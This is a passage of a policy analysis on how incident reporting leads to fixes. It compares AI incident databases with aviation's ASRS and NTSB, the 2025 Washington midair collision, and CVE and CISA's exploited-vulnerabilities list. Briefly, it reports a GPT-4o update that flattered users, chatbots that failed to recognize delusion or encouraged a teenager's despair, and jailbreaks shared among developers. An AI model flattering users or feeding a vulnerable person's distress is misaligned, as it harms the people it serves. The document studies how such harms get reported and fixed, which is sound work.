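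The biggest change came a year after Garcia sued. Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company would end open-ended chats, its main feature, for users under 18. The ban took effect on November 25, 2025, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. No one has traced a change nearly as large to an incident database.

It is harder to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. The company could hardly have designed its October 2024 changes in a day, so it must have begun work before Garcia sued, perhaps because it expected a lawsuit. By the time of the ban, regulators as well as plaintiffs were putting pressure on it. Fortune (2026) notes that the changes may also protect it from further legal action. The announcement alone doesn't show that minors stopped using the feature, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age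 Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

OpenAI has published more about when it made changes. In early August 2025, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Later that month, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company.

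On August 26, the day the lawsuit became public, OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it promised parental controls. The company said it had planned to say more after its next major update, but that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in crises made it important to do so sooner.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised the controls within a month and said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. It released the controls on September 29. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reported that parents could restrict how and when teenagers used ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress. Also in September, 404 Media reported that ChatGPT would guess users'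 ages and might ask for identification.

OpenAI also said in the August post that it was exploring ways for ChatGPT to contact someone a user trusted. That feature took longer, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for adults on May 7, more than eight months later.

These dates suggest that the lawsuit and the publicity around it hastened the announcement, and perhaps the launch, of work that OpenAI had already started. OpenAI might have made changes without the lawsuit. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), it said it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". That may be true, but OpenAI, as a defendant, had obvious reasons to say it.

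Lawsuits are a poor way for other developers to learn what to fix. Garcia's case lasted about 15 months. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle, so no trial established why the chatbot behaved as it did. A competitor could learn that such a product might bring expensive lawsuits, but not which change would have protected Setzer.

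Lawsuits also work best for people who can identify both their injury and the company responsible. Government lawyers can bring a somewhat wider range of claims. In their October 2026 lawsuits, state attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of making misleading claims about safety and collecting children's data without proper consent. Counting Florida's June lawsuit, similar claims are before courts in nine states.

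### Private sharing among the largest developers

Companies can also exchange safety information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that defining the agreement's scope took a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers.

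The result is narrow. Members share information about three things:

- **Vulnerabilities** include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats** include people trying to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** include the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety and security. Members can use it to write tests, improve monitoring or create training data that addresses a known safety gap. The Forum says it brings together the teams who build technical solutions to these risks. Those teams are much closer to training decisions than most people who use tools like *Farsight*, and they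 can immediately try a shared jailbreak on their own model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May 2026, it said the first year of sharing had produced "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

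That is the result incident databases are meant to produce, and it is plausible given who takes part. But the Forum names no product that changed and gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim. Its members also have an interest in making voluntary sharing look successful while governments consider mandatory reporting.

Most of what incident trackers record falls outside the agreement. A biased hiring model or a chatbot that encourages a teenager's despair doesn't fit easily into any of the three categories. Cooperation seems easier when the companies are the victims. *Frontier Model Forum*, a commentary that relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to share methods for detecting Chinese distillation of their models. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The developers bear nearly all of the harm from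 it, so even the simple cost model predicts that they would act.

The Forum shares McGregor's concern about liability, warning that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear lawsuits, regulatory penalties or losing ground to competitors. It also asks governments not to let participation trigger a duty to report, and suggests that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. Some state laws partly address this concern by keeping reports confidential. The Forum's approach might reveal more near misses to its members, but not to the many smaller companies that build on their models. The Forum plans to try sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies.

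The Forum could make its results easier to judge. For each jailbreak that one member shares, the others could record whether it worked on their own models when they received it and whether it still worked a month later. The Forum could then publish the totals without describing the jailbreaks or naming the companies.

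## How aviation turns reports into changes, and where it fails

The Frontier Model Forum's member companies exchange information with each other. In American aviation, individual pilots, controllers and mechanics also file reports, often about their own mistakes. AIID's founder used aviation as one of two models for the database, so aviation's record is a guide to what AI databases could achieve.

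NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of an accident that a shared report might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to alert pilots at other airlines, according to the ASRS newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026). McGregor started AIID to prevent the same kind of repetition.

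### From a pilot's report to an alert

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and also runs air traffic control. After the TWA crash it agreed to pay for an Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and it asked NASA to run the system because NASA doesn't investigate or punish pilots. ASRS opened in April 1976. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

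1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in a flight files a report online or by post.
2. Two analysts, typically former pilots or controllers, read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to ask what happened.
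4. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, which serves as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.
5. The anonymous record goes into a public database.

The phone call in the third step gives ASRS a large advantage over AIID, whose editors can't ask the engineer what was in the logs. Like AIID, though, ASRS doesn't verify its reports, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users of this.

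Pilots have a personal reason to file reports. If a pilot breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within 10 days, the FAA can still record the violation but waives any fine or license suspension. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

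This waiver protects a person from a regulator, but it doesn't protect an airline from a lawsuit and doesn't cover accidents. Copying it would therefore do little to ease the legal fears that discourage AI companies from writing down their failures.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Its analysts have issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 they issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airports.

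Some alerts have led recipients to plan specific changes. In 2023, ASRS passed on a report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport, and an airport representative replied that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. After another alert about two charts that showed different turn directions for a holding pattern, an FAA office gave a date for correcting them. These cases come close to the evidence of uptake that AI databases lack, because they connect a report to a recipient and a stated change. However, NASA chose them as success stories, and the replies don't confirm that the changes were made.

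Even ASRS, a respected government program with expert staff, gets no reply to many of its alerts. According to NASA ASRS's *Program Outputs*, it "has no direct operational authority of its own". An older edition of NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* reports that between 24% and 36% of alerts drew a response each year from 1999 to 2006. The rate was higher in every one of those years when manufacturers were excluded, so manufacturers, the closest equivalent to AI developers, replied less often than other recipients. These figures are old, and a manufacturer can fix something without writing back.

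Manufacturers also seldom asked ASRS to search its records. Between 2014 and 2023, ASRS staff ran 58 searches for the FAA, 43 for airlines and one for an aircraft manufacturer. Manufacturers may have searched the public database themselves. People have run more than 420,000 searches there since 2006.

### Recommendations and orders

A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't force anyone to make them. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new recommendations that year, 14 of them urgent.

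The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it can close it, which usually takes several years, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, has 90 days by law to say in writing whether it will act on a recommendation it receives. Refusing a recommendation therefore leaves a public record, unlike ignoring an ASRS alert or an AIID entry.

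Recipients have historically accepted most NTSB recommendations. *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, an old AVweb article, put the success rate at almost 82% for the more than 12,100 recommendations issued since 1967 across all kinds of transport. That rate may no longer be current, and results vary widely between recipients. The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism center's analysis covered in Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, but the same board made both sets of recommendations, so a careful investigation doesn't guarantee a change.

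Recommendations made after a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, in September 2022 led to stronger maintenance procedures for that type of aircraft, according to the NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive*. Other proposals wait for years because of cost and competing priorities, as the Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* documents.

The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other part and expects the same condition in others of the same design. Nobody may then legally fly an affected aircraft without doing what the directive requires, which may be an inspection, a new part or a limit on how crews use the aircraft.

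Directives can take effect quickly. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, pending inspection. This removed the immediate danger almost a year and a half before the NTSB finished its investigation in June 2025, which determined that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines plane. The FAA could act this early because it knew which aircraft shared the design and had the power to ground them.

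### How much credit reporting deserves

Commercial flying is far safer than it was in 1976, and AI researchers often give shared databases much of the credit. *From Incidents to Insights* repeats this view, but the source it cites is McGregor's 2021 paper, which proposed AIID and argued for such databases.

It is reasonable to credit ASRS with part of the improvement. NASA says it was key to the development of crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and question one another. It also had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity during critical parts of a flight, and on early work toward the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. But in the same newsletter, NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", and the NTSB's chairwoman says the full impact of her agency's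 work is hard to quantify.

Reporting's effect on aviation safety is hard to separate from other causes because reporting works through them. Engines, simulators, navigation equipment and regulation all improved over the same decades. Reports helped show the need for the collision avoidance system TCAS, for example, but engineers had to invent it, and Congress required it after a 1986 midair collision over Cerritos, California. Counting TCAS only as better equipment would therefore understate reporting's contribution, though reporting doesn't deserve all the credit.

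Differences in when countries adopted confidential reporting might help show whether it improves safety. According to NASA's briefing, Britain set up a program in 1982, Canada in 1985 and Brazil in 1997. Researchers could check whether accident or serious incident rates fell faster after each start date than in similar countries without a program. They would have to allow for countries that adopted reporting just after a bad accident, when rates would probably have fallen anyway. Fatal airline accidents are also so rare that one crash could distort a small country's results.

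There is good evidence that aviation reports have led to fixes for particular hazards and contributed to some important rules. That evidence doesn't show how much reporting lowered the accident rate, and anyone who promises similar gains for AI is assuming a figure that aviation's own agencies don't give.

### The midair collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) gave Congress the investigators' full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

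The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter over the shoreline at 200 feet, the highest recommended altitude, would have been only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. The gap was even smaller farther out over the river. Controllers therefore depended on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it.

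That night one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although enough staff were present to split the work. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. They replied that they could see it and asked for visual separation. With 20 seconds left, an automated conflict alert sounded. The controller asked whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of that instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's crew saw the helicopter roughly one second beforehand, and the helicopter's crew apparently never saw the danger.

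Several databases already contained evidence of the risk. The table draws on Homendy's testimony and Price's (2026) presentation to the board, in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports through their airlines | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes from February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports; the FAA had limited access |
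| Cockpit collision warnings | About 15 a month that told a crew to climb or descend | PSA reviewed its own, often months later |
| The FAA's automated risk detection system | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | FAA staff reviewed the reports it generated; PSA had no access |
| Radar records | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA had not used them to track close encounters |
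| Army safety reports | No near misses | The Army had nothing to analyze |

The 390 encounters a month add up to the 15,214 that FlightGlobal reported in March 2025. Many people read too much into that total by taking it as a count of near misses. Aircraft near a busy airport routinely pass within a mile of each other, and many of those pilots could see the other aircraft and were keeping clear of it. The encounters within 500 feet are a better warning sign, and so is Price's finding that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

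### Why the data led to no action

The FAA's automated system generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. Homendy explains that they judged each report subjectively and mostly asked whether someone had broken a rule. On Route 4, a helicopter and a jet could come dangerously close while both crews followed the rules, so reviewers checking for violations were likely to miss the danger. They also didn't normally look up voluntary reports about the same events, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close" for comparing airports.

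Helicopter crews often didn't know they had been involved. When an airplane has TCAS and a nearby helicopter doesn't, only the airplane's crew gets the warning. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards. One operator that did learn about its part in these events changed its procedures. This is only one case, but a trial of sending AI incident entries directly to product teams would test for the same kind of change.

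The Army could have learned more on its own. It didn't take part in the main program for sharing aviation safety data, didn't request FAA data and had no program to analyze its helicopters' flight data. In the year before the collision, the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports. They told investigators they felt free to raise concerns, so fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the lack of reports. A battalion safety officer estimated spending a quarter of their time on aviation and the rest on matters such as occupational health.

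Controllers at the airport had recognized the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group that suggested moving or eliminating that part of Route 4. The group repeated the suggestion in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation from senior management for why it wasn't adopted. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying that hotspots are "associated with ground or surface movement". Some helicopter operators had raised concerns too, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*.

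FAA rules also required a yearly review of the helicopter chart, an obvious time to consider these proposals, but the agency could not give investigators any record that it had done one.

Moving the route would have had drawbacks. The airport was handling heavy traffic in a small space, and an operations manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". Visual separation helped them do that, and its success on thousands of occasions made it look safer than it was. Some staff who objected to unsafe practices feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring. Yet controllers had filed 520 voluntary reports related to the airport between 2011 and 2023 and said they were comfortable doing so. Protection for reporting a problem evidently doesn't always extend to people who keep insisting that management fix it.

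The NTSB's statement of probable cause, which FLYING's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reproduces, includes the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision". The chain from event to decision failed at the decision, after people had recorded the close calls, controllers had diagnosed the cause, and the proposal had reached the organization that could carry it out.

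The FAA's role matters most for AI. With the Alaska Airlines panel, the FAA was an outside regulator imposing a cost on Boeing and the airlines. With Route 4, it had approved the route, controlled the traffic, held most of the data and would have had to accept the disruption itself. An internal office set up in 2004 to oversee the air traffic organization didn't prevent the failure. An AI company that holds the logs, judges how serious incidents are and decides whether to delay its own product is in a similar position to the FAA with Route 4.

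### What changed after 67 deaths

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic around the airport immediately after the collision. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended closing the dangerous part of Route 4 whenever runway 33 was in use. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from the charts. Controllers had been asking for roughly that change since the 2013 near miss.

The FAA also began combining radar records, collision warnings and near-miss reports to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes. The information and software were available before the collision, but the agency became willing to treat the question as urgent only afterward.

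More expensive changes have taken longer. Aircraft in crowded airspace generally have to broadcast their position with ADS-B Out, but they don't have to carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots nearby aircraft. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB recommended traffic alerts of this kind for air tours in busy areas. In November 2024, two months before the Washington collision, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further requirements. The recommendations would not have covered Flight 5342, but when investigators simulated the collision with such a system on the jet, the crew got their first warning 59 seconds before impact, compared with about 20 seconds in reality.

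The final investigation led to 50 recommendations, including one to require ADS-B In. Six months after adopting them, the NTSB praised Congress for its efforts but said that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious gaps. On December 7, 2026, leaders of four congressional committees reached a final agreement on legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). The bill would require ADS-B In on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on high-security missions (ABC News, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). Nearly two years after the collision, it still needed a vote, although victims' families had repeatedly traveled to the Capitol to press for it.

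### Which of aviation's conditions AI shares

Even when aviation's system works well, it depends on conditions that AI only partly shares:

| Condition | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few manufacturers | A handful of companies build nearly all large airliners | A few companies build the most capable models, but thousands build products on top of them |
| Common equipment | Many airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades | Many products share a model but differ in instructions, tools and permissions, and developers replace models quickly |
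| Licensed reporters | Pilots, controllers and mechanics hold licenses, so a waiver of penalties is valuable to them | Engineers and users generally have no license at stake, so a regulator has nothing similar to waive |
| Visible harm | Crashes are obvious, and radar records many near misses | A deleted database is obvious, but a biased credit score may not be, and companies hold the logs |
| Authority to ground a product | The FAA can ground every aircraft of a type | It varies: US regulators can force recalls of driving software, but chatbots and coding agents have no equivalent of the FAA |

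Aircraft stay in use much longer than AI models, which affects what kind of recommendation would be useful. The NTSB can spend a year on an investigation and several more pressing for a repair because the aircraft will still be flying. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model less than four months after withdrawing the flattering update. An investigator who took a year to explain a fault in one model would often be describing a product few people still used. Recommendations about lasting practices, such as which tests can block a launch or what permissions an agent gets by default, would stay useful longer.

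AI has some advantages over aviation. OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o for its users in about a day, whereas replacing a part across a fleet of aircraft can take months or years. Software can also record exactly what an agent did, and engineers can rerun the same task many times without endangering anyone.

Coding agents fit the aviation model better than most AI products because many companies use the same few agents and the victims can often document the harm themselves. An ASRS for coding agents could accept confidential reports from users and from the developers' own staff. Instead of a waived penalty, it would need another incentive, perhaps a legal ban on retaliation and a promise to tell people who report what happened to their reports. Air traffic controllers had the waiver but often lacked the other two.

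### The case against the analogy, and a reply

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards and colleagues accept that AIID's reliance on news reports keeps it from serving its original, aviation-inspired purpose. Aviation databases rely on investigations by specialists within one industry, while AIID covers many industries and has no investigators. The paper suggests using AIID to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to AI harms, which is worthwhile but won't help engineers fix their systems.

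The criticism is right about AIID, but it is weaker as an objection to learning from aviation, because AIID copied only the easiest part of the system, a public list. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes copying much more. Companies would have a legal duty to report certain incidents, with voluntary reporting for events outside that duty and public reporting of the kind AIID relies on. An independent board would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes. Dixon and Frase cite American healthcare as an example of what happens without such a structure. Voluntary reporting there missed many incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

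There is some evidence that investigation works for AI. After a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian, in 2018, government investigators published detailed findings. Richards and colleagues point to a later study that used these and other public reports to identify 24 sources of risk in the technology, the organization and its culture. They call the case unusual because most AIID incidents have no such reports. This supports Dixon and Frase, since the main difference was that someone with the power to obtain evidence had investigated.

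The Washington collision is a harder test of their proposal. Aviation already had mandatory and voluntary reports, automated detection and an independent board, yet the FAA left Route 4 where it was. The board had the most influence after people had died. Before that, the controllers' proposals had no deadline, nobody had to reply to them, and no outsider could ask why management had turned them down.

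An AI incident board could apply that lesson to near misses from the start. Suppose it recommended that every coding agent check whether a database is live before deleting anything. The law could require each developer to publish an answer within 90 days. A developer might say that it had made the change and give test results, that the check slowed the agent too much, or that users should be responsible for supplying the right address. Outsiders could tell from any of these answers whether the obstacle was ignorance, lost speed or a disagreement about responsibility, and the board could follow up on refusals before the next loss.

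## How software vulnerability registries get flaws fixed, and why AI flaws fit them badly

AIID's founder also used CVE, the shared numbering system for software flaws, as a model. Software security already has deadlines like the 90-day deadline for a response that an AI incident board could set. A person who finds a flaw can give the vendor a deadline for fixing it, and the US government gives its own agencies a deadline for installing the fix. A flaw stays dangerous until the vendor has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so a registry has to influence both software developers and the organizations that use their software.

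### From a private report to a federal deadline

For example, CVE-2026-111497 is a flaw in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on many web servers. It could let an attacker crash a server or possibly run malicious code on it, according to *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw* (Rojas, 2026).

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it to the vendor privately and says when they will publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, has long given vendors 90 days. The vendor gets time to write a fix before attackers learn about the flaw, and a reason not to delay.

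The flaw then needs a number, which many vendors can issue for their own products. If a vendor can't, MITRE prefers that the vendor request one, but it will accept a valid request from the finder if the vendor refuses or doesn't respond. A vendor therefore can't keep a flaw out of the registry by ignoring the finder, though it can dispute the record.

The Node.js project published its flaw on October 21, 2026, along with updates for every version it still supports, so users could install a fix on the day they learned of the problem. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, typically picks up a new CVE record within an hour. NIST staff have traditionally added a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. Security scanners use these lists to find which of an organization's computers need the update.

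The last step depends on whether attackers are using the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that hackers were exploiting this one and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix it by November 10, which was 20 days after the project published the flaw.

Since November 2021, CISA has kept a list of flaws that attackers have exploited, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, set three conditions for adding a flaw: a CVE number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy. When CISA's staff can't find a remedy, they contact the vendor and urge it to hurry, according to *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley. This is one of the few ways the list puts direct pressure on developers.

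The 2021 directive gave agencies two weeks to fix most listed flaws and six months to fix those with numbers assigned before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't fix a machine in time had to take it off the network. Agencies also had to report their progress, but they faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

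In June 2026 CISA replaced this directive with a new one, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). An agency now works out its deadline from four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on the exploited list?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE number, so the agency only has to answer the first. The fixed deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. In the most serious cases the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

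On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days left to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The deadline came from CISA, which has legal authority over those agencies. No AI incident database imposes a comparable deadline, and neither does CVE on its own.

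### What the number adds to publicity

An administrator who reads in the news that Node.js has a dangerous flaw still doesn't know which of their servers are affected. The CVE number connects the vendor's announcement to a scanner's results and to CISA's order. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (CVE Program, 2024) describe the number's purpose as letting different parties share information, confident that they mean the same flaw. AI incident trackers can't offer that confidence. For example, neither AIM nor AIID establishes whether the GPT-5.6 Sol deletions had the same cause.

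The number also helps the information reach people who never look for it. Goldstein and colleagues list several security companies, including Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, that have built CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities into their products. An administrator who has never visited the agency's website can therefore see a warning next to the name of the affected machine. *Farsight* and Trustible attempt something similar for AI incidents, but they can only estimate relevance by comparing texts, whereas a scanner can check which version is installed.

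Outsiders can also measure how long repairs take, because anyone permitted to scan the same machines a month later can see which ones still have the flaw. This is why repair times are available for thousands of organizations in software security, but not for how long developers take to apply the lessons of AI incidents.

However, a flaw's number doesn't show how urgently it needs fixing. CISA estimated in its 2021 directive that attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all numbered flaws. They began exploiting half of those within two days of disclosure and three-quarters within 28 days. A list of exploited flaws therefore comes too late for the first victims and mainly helps protect everyone else.

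### Does disclosure make vendors faster?

The best evidence about developers comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched more severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

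If a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while a flaw was secret, half of such flaws would still be unpatched after about 34 days. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 5%, that time would fall to about 14 days.

Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted data from Arora and colleagues on flaws from 2001 to 2003. The publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. The blogger suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and that vendors fix those first. If so, a simple comparison would make publicity look harmful even if it helped.

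The blogger then adjusted for severity and other factors, and concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch. This would support Arora and colleagues, although with a smaller effect, but the published results don't seem to justify that conclusion. In this type of statistical model, a positive number means that patches arrive sooner, and the average effect labeled as private reporting is positive. Either the blogger misread the result or the label is wrong. The model also fits the data poorly, so the reanalysis gives little reason to revise the original finding in either direction.

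The original finding also rests on data more than 20 years old, and vendors now have larger security teams and can often update software automatically. The study measured the effect of making a flaw public, not of adding it to a registry. Someone who reports a flaw privately can warn the vendor that publication is coming. AIID mostly records events that journalists have already published, so its editors usually can't give that warning. Copying what worked for software would require private reports with publication deadlines.

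### Does the exploited list make users faster?

According to CISA's own figures, federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of the listed flaws by the time the list reached 1,000 flaws. The share of listed flaws that remained exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scanning service. On average, organizations fixed listed flaws nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster when the affected machine faced the internet.

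The gap between 72% and 31% suggests that the legal duty mattered, because both groups could read the same list and only the agencies had to fix the flaws on it by a deadline. But the agencies also had a government dashboard that showed their unfixed flaws, and the other group had volunteered for scanning. The figures don't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the deadline.

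Bitsight, a company that scans organizations' systems from outside, found a larger gap. The Record reported that organizations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws and 621 days to fix others, so they fixed listed flaws about three and a half times as fast. Some of that gap exists because listed flaws tend to be more severe. Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?* reports that among critical flaws, organizations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast. For medium-severity flaws, listing made almost no difference.

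Even the 2.6 figure probably overstates the list's effect. CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and a company may hurry to fix such a flaw after its vendor or the news reports the attacks. A better test would use flaws that CISA listed some weeks after security companies first reported attacks. If repairs sped up when the reports came out, publicity would explain most of the effect, but a second speedup on the day of listing, larger at federal agencies than elsewhere, would be good evidence that the list and its deadlines also speed up repairs.

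Many organizations still fail to fix these flaws. The more than 13,000 organizations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. (Bitsight's 174 days came from a different sample and method, so the two medians don't show a trend.) The data predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw hunting, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so that surge doesn't explain the decline. Verizon's researchers think organizations often have more flaws than they have time to patch.

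This result gives reason to doubt that better databases alone would lead AI companies to fix more flaws. These organizations had an exact identifier, proof of real attacks and a remedy for each flaw, but most of the work was still unfinished. Better information seems to speed up repairs, but organizations still need staff to make them.

### A funding scare and a flood of AI-found flaws

In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract to run CVE would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute, and the program has continued since. A lapse could have stopped the supply of new CVE numbers, which scanners and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities need. AIID depends on a small nonprofit, so it is probably no less fragile than CVE, but far fewer people would notice on the first day if it stopped.

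NVD already had a large backlog, which developed in early 2024 and which NIST (2026) admitted it had been unable to clear. NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. On April 15, 2026, it stopped trying to analyze every flaw. It now prioritizes certain flaws, including those on CISA's exploited list and those in critical software, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. Other flaws still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority". It moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled".

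A flaw can therefore have a number and still lack the product list that some scanners rely on. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has already provided one. This avoids duplicate work, but vendors often submit flaws in their own products, so the only score may now come from the company with the most reason to play the flaw down. Users can ask NIST to score a particular flaw.

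These changes came just before the biggest increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported 18,247 new CVE records so far in 2026, an average of 174 a day, which implies a date in mid-April. An industry forum had forecast about 50,000 for the year, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected 70,135. The total reached 106,057 by the end of November, according to Epoch AI. If the two counts are comparable, the average since mid-April has been about 380 a day. Even at its record pace of 2025, NIST could have analyzed only about 40% of the year's flaws.

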